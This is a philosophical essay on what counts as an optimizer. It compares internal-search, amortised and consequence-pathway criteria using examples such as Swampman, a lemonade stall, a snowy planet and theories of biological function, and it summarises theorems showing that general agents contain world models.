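In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson published a thought experiment in which lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which he called Swampman, walks to his house and greets his friends. Davidson argued that it can't recognize them, because it has never met them, and that its words mean nothing, because it never learned them.

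Suppose lightning produces a copy of the stall owner on Monday morning. The copy seems to remember selling 60 cups at 4 and 50 at 5, does the same arithmetic and charges 6. It earns 160 coins. But neither the sales at 4 and 5 nor anything else about how much people in the town will pay affected its brain. So no pathway connects the general fact about prices to the copy's choice, although one does connect it to the original owner's choice, which looks identical.

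One can accept this, just as the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who explain an organ's function by what it was selected for, accept that Swampman's heart has no function. But the copied owner does compare predicted profits, and the predicted 160 coins causes it to choose a price of 6, so it is optimizing for predicted profit from the start. It also passes the intervention test, since it would change its price after a few days of poor sales. By Tuesday it has a real record of one day's sales, and if that record leads it to keep charging 6, it is optimizing for actual profit as well.

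A chance copy of the chess table is a clearer case. Suppose someone fills a table with random moves and every one happens to be the best. The program that plays from it would win every winnable position and get the highest possible score on any measure based on results. But it seems right to call this luck, because nothing has ever worked out where the moves lead, and nothing would correct the table if the rules changed. The copied owner is harder to dismiss as luck. Treating it as a planner helps predict what it will charge tomorrow, and its missing history doesn't make those predictions any worse.

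### Searching now or relying on an earlier search

Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of process. A selection process, such as simulated annealing, can try many candidates, find out how good each one is and discard the bad ones. A control process, such as guiding a missile, has only one attempt. The missile can't fly several courses and keep the best, so every move it makes affects the outcome. Planning uses selection to carry out control. The stall owner compares several prices in her head but can put only one on her sign. Her scores for those prices are predictions, and she won't find out what the rejected prices would have earned.

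Evan Hubinger and co-authors proposed a stricter test in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), under which a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, by the pseudonymous forum writer DragonGod, defines "mechanistic" optimization similarly and adds that the procedure must evaluate the objective on the candidates. This would exclude the pricing formula, which never calculates a profit.

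| System | Does it compare candidates itself? | Where does its information about consequences come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Stall owner on Monday | Yes | Sales at other prices |
| Rat that presses from habit | No | Its own rewarded presses |
| Pricing formula | No | The three numbers it receives |
| Guess-and-check program | Yes | Profits it works out from those numbers |
| Chess program with a table | No | The search that produced the table |
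| Chance copy of the stall owner | Yes | Nowhere |

The internal search criterion counts the chance copy as an optimizer but excludes the rat, the formula and the table. The consequence pathway criterion, read broadly, includes those three and excludes the chance copy. It seems better for explaining why a system behaves well in the conditions that shaped it. Internal search is more useful for predicting what the system will do in new conditions, because a system that compares candidate actions can choose one it has never taken.

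Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, draws a related distinction between direct and amortised optimization. A direct optimizer works out an answer to each problem as it arises. An amortised optimizer has learned from many solved problems which answers go with which situations, so it can respond without searching. The stall owner could do her sums for every month of the year, write the results on a card, and then run the stall from the card. This would save effort, but the card could become outdated. When lemons double in price, an owner who does the sums afresh raises her prices that day, while one who relies on the card keeps the old ones. Rats differ similarly when an experimenter spoils their food.

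DragonGod argues that so much behaviour comes from the card because selection works on actual consequences, over whole lifetimes and many generations, and so doesn't need to predict them. A planner does, which takes a lot of computation and, in chaotic conditions, is impossible beyond a certain point. A child who had to work out how a stubbed toe might affect her chances of having children would be slow to protect her feet. Avoiding pain is much easier, and evolution has already linked pain to such injuries. DragonGod concludes that most human thinking isn't a search over consequences, because most of the work of evaluating them took place during selection.

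This doesn't mean selection is faster. One commenter on the essay estimated that human evolution can gain at most about 75 bits of information per generation from selection, and thought a programmer writes more than that in a single line of code. Another replied that evolution's bits are better because they come from testing a whole organism in a complicated world. A third suggested that even a powerful planner would use stored rules for most decisions and save explicit planning for unfamiliar situations and for revising the rules.

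DragonGod also speculates that everything that behaves like an optimizer either searches internally or is the product of an optimization process. The random chess table would be an exception, but no such table is likely to exist. So in practice, a fixed policy that reliably steers to a distant goal is very strong evidence of an earlier search.

### Must a capable agent contain a model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain information about what its actions do. By an agent they mean a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a list of steps, such as reaching one state and then moving directly to another, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest list. The theorem makes these assumptions:

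- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The probabilities with which actions lead to states don't change over time.
- The agent sees the full state of the world and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who knows only which actions the agent picks for which goals can then estimate P with an error of at most

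√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the mouse on the ice could follow instructions. We tell it to choose right from the middle square 20 times, and to bet on either slipping at most k times or slipping more than k times. Its first move must show which bet it has chosen. It slips with probability 0.25, so the chance of at most 4 slips is 41% and the chance of at most 5 is 62%. A perfect agent therefore bets on more than 4 slips when k is 4 and on at most 5 slips when k is 5. We can infer from this switch that it slips about 5 times in 20, without watching it slip.

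This goal has a depth of 41 because each attempt takes two steps and the opening move takes one. At that depth, the formula limits a perfect agent's error to about 0.10. If the agent achieves only 80% of the best possible success rate, the limit is 0.11. With ten times as many attempts, the limit for a perfect agent falls to 0.03. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the fourth assumption, but the average error still fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

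The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next moment. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal of the form "be in one of these states immediately after your next action" while its choices put no limit on any single value of P. A rat that wants food right now only needs to know which lever is more likely to deliver it, and would choose the same lever if that probability were 90% instead of 80%.

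*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. At one half, it could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. Randomness also makes the estimate worse. For the mouse with δ = 0.2, the limit on the error rises from 0.11 to 0.22. The paper also shows that, for agents that don't choose at random, choices between just two lists of steps are enough.

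Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that observe little or nothing of the state they are in. The extension works because the goals still refer to the real states and there is no time limit. The agent can act at random until it has made its 20 attempts, so it needs knowledge only for the opening bet, and it may win without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

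These theorems only partly support the storage clause. They show that a sufficiently general agent has to retain information about what its actions do, not just which actions have worked. Outcome devaluation shows the same need on a small scale, because the rat's wants change while the lever stays the same, and a rat that has stored only the strength of a habit can't adjust. But the theorems don't cover the rat, the bacterium or the zebra herd, because none of them can take on a wide range of goals. Evidence that they store consequences has to come from elsewhere, such as the experiments on bacteria that can't adjust their methyl groups.

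Richens and colleagues write that a general agent must have *learned* its model, but their proof concerns only what the agent's choices reveal, not how the agent came to make them. A copy of a general agent that arose by chance would make the same choices and so contain the same model, even though the world had no part in shaping those choices. Richens and colleagues also say they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan. It might have a separate part that makes predictions, or only a very large table of which action to take for which goal. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the agent stores information about consequences, but leaves open whether those consequences had any part in putting the information there.

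## Feedback loops that meet the definition but do not look like optimization

Philosophers of biology were arguing about something close to the consequence pathway decades ago. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed a short account of what it means for a thing to have a function. On his account, the function of X is Z if

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z results from X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, and blood moves because hearts are there, so pumping blood is the function of hearts. Other philosophers soon found loops that meet both conditions, but hardly anyone would say these loops involve a function. They are also a problem for the proposed definition of optimization, which may be too broad.

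### How close Wright's account is to the definition

Wright's second condition is the same as the definition's first clause, with X as the action and Z as its consequence. His first condition roughly covers the third and fourth clauses, because it requires the consequence to help explain why X is there.

Wright doesn't mention a store. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, describes such loops as cycles in which X does Y at one time and, as a result, X or something of the same type is around to do Y later. Something has to connect the two times, but Wright's conditions don't specify what. His conditions also concern why a thing is there, and don't require an action to happen more often. A single object can be there because of its effects even if nothing about it repeats.

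The word "because" introduces something like a baseline. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, explains that earlier philosophers such as Carl Hempel expected a functional explanation to let us infer that hearts exist, but we can't infer this from the fact that hearts pump blood. Wright required only that an explanation rule out some of the alternatives, or make them less likely, and the context determines which alternatives matter.

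Wright mainly wanted to separate functions from lucky benefits, and the consequence pathway also does this well. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of fruit flies, which grow into smaller adults in hot places because heat speeds up their development. Larger flies survive dry air better. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot areas are humid and the cool ones dry, so the flies grow large where size helps them survive. Around Puerto Rico, the hot areas are dry, so the same metabolism makes flies small where they would do better to be large. Godfrey-Smith denies that the metabolism has the function of adjusting the flies' size, even in the lucky population, because fly physiology makes the effect inevitable. The definition also excludes this case, because the benefit did not help cause the effect.

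### A hose, a stick and a snowy planet

Christopher Boorse's *Wright on functions* (1976) contains the best-known counterexample to Wright's account of function. A scientist connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. He switches the laser on and notices a break in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The gas escapes because of the break, and the break remains because the gas stopped him from mending it, so on Wright's account the function of the break is to release gas.

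The hose can leak or not leak, so the action has an alternative. The scientist's unconsciousness stores the leak's consequence, since it outlasts any one breath of gas and determines whether anyone mends the hose later. The leak also becomes more frequent. If he would have mended the hose in 5 minutes but lies unconscious for an hour, it leaks for 60 minutes of that hour instead of 5, a factor of 12, or 3.6 bits. The example also passes the intervention test, because he would have mended the hose if it had leaked only air.

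The loop can meet the definition even though the hose itself stores nothing, because the store is in the scientist. Similarly, the bottle-cap company kept its store in a drawing, and people keep theirs in notebooks. If we draw the boundary around the whole laboratory, the store is inside it, and the laboratory counts as an optimizer for unconscious scientists.

In Mark Bedau's counterexample, a stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The stick creates this backwash only while it is pinned. Godfrey-Smith adapts a similar case from Boorse, in which a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one and would wash away if it didn't.

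The stick can stay or drift off, and it stays much longer than it would without the backwash. It fits the second clause less well, because the backwash is the consequence itself rather than a trace of it. If someone lifted the stick out, the water would soon flow past the rock as before. If a store has to outlast the consequence it records, the definition excludes both the stick and the small rock, which stays put because the large one is pressing on it now. Both meet Wright's conditions. A more lenient reader could say that the swirling water carries a brief trace, much as a rolling ball's speed does, because it takes a moment to slow down.

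The feedback loop between snow and cooling is harder to exclude. In an online discussion, someone suggested that there is optimization wherever there is a feedback loop. Abram Demski replied that if this meant only negative feedback, all optimization would be a way of keeping things steady, which doesn't fit an optimizer whose goal is always more of something. If it included positive feedback, it would cover a planet with plenty of water where snow cools the surface by reflecting sunlight, which leads to more snow. Demski wasn't sure whether to count this as optimization, but the other participant was happy to.

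Water can fall as rain or as snow, and snow cools the planet. The store is the temperature of the ground and the sea, which can stay low for months. To work out the rise in frequency, suppose that if soot made the snow as dark as bare ground, there would be 20 snowy days a year. Suppose also that each day of white snow cools the planet enough to add half a snowy day the next year. If sₜ is the number of snowy days in year t, then

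sₜ₊₁ = 20 + 0.5 × sₜ.

The number of snowy days a year rises from 20 to 30, 35 and 37.5, and approaches 40, which is double the baseline, or 1 bit. If each snowy day added more than one the next year, the snow would spread until something else stopped it. The planet also passes the intervention test, because if someone spread soot on the snow every winter, the number would fall back towards 20.

So the snow meets all four clauses, and its store is at least as good as a bacterium's.

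An obvious fix is to require that the action stop and start again, as lever presses do. This would exclude the hose, which breaks only once, and the stick, which gets stuck only once. It wouldn't exclude the planet, because each snowfall is a new event, but it would exclude the bacterium, whose action is to keep going. Explaining why something persists is also a respectable use of these ideas. Godfrey-Smith thinks that when biologists give a trait's function, they often mean to explain why it has lasted recently, which may differ from why it first spread.

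Simplicity doesn't seem to be why these loops don't look like optimization. We could add clouds, ocean currents and algae to the snow loop, and the planet still wouldn't be much like the rat. Bedau makes a similar argument about goals in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Ernest Nagel had tried to exclude pendulums and marbles in bowls from the class of goal-directed systems by requiring at least two independent variables to govern the behaviour. Bedau adds a second variable by hanging the pendulum from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If the requirement is for two independent forces that restore the pendulum to its resting place, he puts a magnet under a steel bob. He then has a waterfall power the magnet and traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge control the temperature, and the pendulum is no more goal-directed than before.

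### Selection among variants

Ruth Millikan's repair restricts functions to things that descend by copying from earlier things of the same kind. In Godfrey-Smith's summary, a thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains, through selection, why the present ones exist. Karen Neander's version for biology defines a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the organism's ancestors.

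This rules out the hose and the stick, since the break isn't a copy of an earlier break and the stick has no ancestors that got stuck. It also rules out the snow, though less obviously, because earlier snow helps produce later snow but the later snow doesn't inherit anything from it. If algae turn one winter's snow pink, the next winter's snow still falls white, so whiter snow can't become more common by passing on its whiteness.

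Godfrey-Smith points out that the repair makes the account less general. Fred Dretske had used the same basic idea for learning. On his view, a state in an animal's brain gets the function of indicating something when learning recruits it to cause a movement *because* it indicates that thing. This fits Wright's formula but not Millikan's, because a brain state recruited in one animal's lifetime doesn't seem to belong to a line of copies. Godfrey-Smith accepts this loss of generality in an account of biological functions. It matters much more for a definition of optimization, since the rat was the main example. Calling each press a copy of earlier presses stretches the word "copy" quite far, although a rat that got food by pressing with its left paw may well go on using that paw.

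*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) drops the requirement that things reproduce. It defines a trait's function as the activity that helped its bearers to multiply *or to last* better than others in the same population. This definition fits the rat much better, because connections between nerve cells don't have offspring, but the brain keeps some and loses others, partly depending on what they do.

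The definition also seems to fit a beach. Waves wear away soft rocks faster than hard ones, so after a few centuries most of the remaining rocks are hard. This might suggest that their hardness has the function of resisting erosion. According to *Functions and Populations* (Garson, 2024), it can have that function only if the rocks form a population, meaning a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. If the rocks wear away independently, they aren't a population, and their hardness has no function. Critics doubt that this definition of a population can exclude such cases.

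Separate patches of melting snow show why one might share that doubt. Clean patches reflect more sunlight than dirty ones, so they last longer. Each patch also cools the air a little, which helps its neighbours last. The patches seem to qualify as a population under the definition just given, and the whiteness of the clean ones would have the function of reflecting sunlight. Requiring the individuals to compete would exclude the patches, since they help each other, but that would add a condition.

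Other work gives some reason to apply such concepts more broadly. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, find that Garson's theory avoids some of the objections to applying selected effects to ecology. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, argues that every attempt to keep functions out of lifeless nature has failed, so we should accept that they exist there, to a lesser degree. His main example is the evolution of minerals. Someone who reasoned the same way about optimization could accept the snowy planet as a very weak optimizer.

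Millikan can also reply to counterexamples that she didn't intend her definition to capture how people ordinarily use the word "function". It therefore doesn't fail just because some of its implications sound odd, such as that Swampman's heart has no function. A defender of the consequence pathway could say the same about the snow. But this reply only helps if the definition is useful, and grouping the planet with the rat would make it less useful for predicting how a system will behave when its circumstances change.

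Food strengthens whichever action produced it (or, in superstition, merely preceded it). If someone moves the wire from the lever to a chain, the rat comes to pull the chain. This feature of selection doesn't require copies, and the snow lacks it. Cold brings snow whatever caused the cold, so if volcanic dust cooled the planet, there would be more snow but no more eruptions. The hose is like the snow in this respect, because the scientist would have left it unmended for just as long if he had hit his head.

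This suggests adding the credit-assignment requirement, that the consequence must favour whichever action led to it, which would also exclude the restless rat. The bacterium passes, since a rise in attractant prolongs a run in any direction. The zebras pass because if stripes saved them from lions and speed didn't, stripes would spread. The hose and the snow fail. The small rock in the stream arguably passes, because if a log had been holding up the large rock instead, the log would have stayed in place. To exclude the small rock, we must still require that a store outlast the consequence.

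### Must the consequence be good for something?

Bedau thinks a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl lacks a goal because its behaviour needn't be of value to anything. To support this, he imagines an animal with an organ of balance that works like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves the same way, but its movement is now good for the animal, and the organ is part of a goal-directed system.

In Bedau's sense, X is good for Y only if Y has interests that don't depend on what anyone else wants from Y, and X promotes those interests or is part of them. Water is good for a plant, which can do well or badly even though it has no feelings. A steady flow of water also keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, because whirlpools, like sticks, stones and presumably planets, have no interests.

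| Case | Comes from selected copies? | Lasted or multiplied better within a population? | Good for something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast running in zebras | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rat's lever pressing | Only if presses count as copies | Yes, through connections in its brain | Usually |
| The break in the hose | No | No | No |
| The pinned stick | No | No | No |
| The snow | No | Arguably, for separate patches | Only if something benefits from the cold |

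If polar animals live on the snowy planet, the cold benefits them. It would be strange if their arrival turned the climate into an optimizer, since the feedback loop runs exactly as it did before. For the loop to count as optimization, the benefit would have to be part of the reason the action continues.

Godfrey-Smith discusses a case from the philosopher Philip Kitcher in which a screw falls into a machine and happens to make a connection that the designer overlooked and that the machine needs to work. Kitcher says the screw has the function of making the connection, and Godfrey-Smith disagrees because the screw is there by chance. But suppose the owner would have taken a broken machine apart and removed the loose screw. The screw then stays because of what it does, like the break in the hose. In both cases, an effect stops a person from interfering. The owner leaves the screw alone because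 the machine works, which is what she wants, whereas the gas prevents the scientist from acting on what he wants. This difference makes it much more natural to say that the screw has acquired a function, and it supports Bedau's view that value matters.

For optimization, though, requiring that the result be good for someone seems too strong. A rat that learns to press a lever for a harmful drug may press until it makes itself ill. Bedau could reply that getting the drug satisfies one of the rat's interests, but then "good for" comes close to meaning "whatever the rat works for". The requirement would also exclude systems whose results benefit nobody, including some of the dangerous ones that motivate the search for a definition.

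Capraru proposes adding a different clause to accounts like Wright's, requiring that a function also contribute to a goal. This may work for functions, but it would make a definition of optimization close to circular, because people often explain a goal as something a system optimizes for.

### Elster's missing loop

Letting in too much is only half of the problem that Wright's successors worked on. Social scientists often explain a custom or institution by its benefits without showing that those benefits keep it going. Jon Elster, a social theorist, set out around 1980 what such an explanation would need. A pattern of behaviour X is explained by its function Y for a group Z only if

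1. Y is an effect of X;
2. Y benefits Z;
3. the people who produce X don't intend Y;
4. the members of Z don't recognize Y, or at least don't recognize that X causes it;
5. Y maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

The third and fourth conditions distinguish functional explanations from ordinary explanations by people's intentions. The definition of optimization has no equivalent conditions, so it also covers an engineer who knows exactly why she chose a deeper thread for a bottle cap. The second condition resembles Bedau's. The fifth is the consequence pathway, and Elster complained that social scientists usually leave it out, showing that X has a benefit and then writing as if that explained X.

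One of his examples comes from the sociologist Lewis Coser, who wrote that conflict within and between bureaucracies keeps them from becoming rigid. Suppose this is true because officials who argue notice outdated rules sooner, which helps their departments adapt. The definition's first clause then holds, but that doesn't explain why officials argue. They may argue because they want the same promotions. For the intervention test, we suppose instead that conflict made departments *more* rigid. If officials would still compete for promotion and argue just as much, then the supposed benefit doesn't affect how much conflict there is and can't explain it.

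A better explanation would have to supply the rest of the pathway. Perhaps governments close rigid departments and model new ones on those that adapted, including their habit of open argument. The consequences of arguing would then be stored in which departments and rules survive, and we could look for evidence that quarrelsome departments last longer. *"Why" Functions* defends functional explanations of cultural practices on similar grounds. A practice's consequences can help explain its presence if some process selected it over other options because of those consequences. Elster himself discussed firms, where the loop is at least plausible. A firm may follow a rule of thumb for setting prices without knowing why it works, and if the rule is profitable, the firm grows while its rivals go bankrupt.

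The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Elster asked for too much by requiring a known mechanism. People knew that striking a match makes it light long before they knew about oxygen, and we could similarly have good evidence that an institution exists because of its benefits without knowing the mechanism. If departments came to argue more wherever argument would help them, and not elsewhere, that would be such evidence. Elster worried that a pattern like this could have another cause. For example, fast-changing industries might attract argumentative people and also punish rigidity.

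Cohen is right that one can show that behaviour depends on its consequences without knowing the mechanism, as an experimenter does when she rewires a lever. But a comparison between existing departments isn't an experiment. Coser identified a benefit but had neither an experiment nor a mechanism to show that the behaviour depended on it.

### Which consequence keeps the action going?

A heart's beating moves blood and also makes a thumping noise. Hearts that do both have become universal among mammals, but mammals don't have hearts in order to make a noise. An account of functions therefore has to identify which consequence is the function.

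Sober distinguished selection *of* from selection *for* to deal with this kind of problem. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984) he describes a child's toy, a closed tube divided by shelves with holes that get smaller from each shelf to the next. The tube contains balls of several sizes, each size a different colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, only the green balls reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness and not for greenness, because a ball gets through the holes by being small. If someone painted the small balls red, they would still reach the bottom.

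Similarly, natural selection favored hearts that make noise, but it favored them for pumping. A silent heart that pumped equally well would have spread just as easily, while one that thumped without moving any blood would have killed its owner. The definition gives the same answer, because the noise of beating isn't part of what causes there to be more beating hearts.

One exception is Garson's example of a doctor who hears something wrong in a patient's heartbeat and treats the problem in time. The heart is then still there partly because of the noise it made. This meets all four clauses of the definition of optimization, as the treated liver did, and the doctor's diagnosis is the store. Millikan's requirement excludes the case, since nobody inherits the heart because of the diagnosis.

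Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. On this account, heart sounds could have a function in medical diagnosis even if they had never kept anyone alive. Similarly, a physiologist who says that the sheaths around nerve fibres make signals travel efficiently may only be explaining how the brain works, not why the sheaths are there. Godfrey-Smith accepts both this kind of function and the kind that explains why a thing is there, and thinks that trying to merge them causes confusion.

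The idea of "selection for" doesn't settle which consequence counts, because consequences come in chains. The heart contracts, blood moves, oxygen reaches the muscles, and the animal escapes from a lion and later has foals. Each step helped hearts to spread. Kenton and colleagues' method of cutting off a consequence's further effects would leave only the last step, since natural selection stops favouring a heart that no longer helps its owner to reproduce. But reproduction is also the last step for eyes and kidneys, so this answer doesn't distinguish hearts from other organs.

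The explanation for a heart depends on which alternatives it competed with. Suppose every zebra in a herd has a heart that pumps equally well, and then a variant appears that pumps just as well using less energy. The variant spreads because it saves energy, even though a zebra whose heart didn't pump would die at once. Pumping explains why zebras have hearts at all, and saving energy explains why they have this heart rather than the older one.
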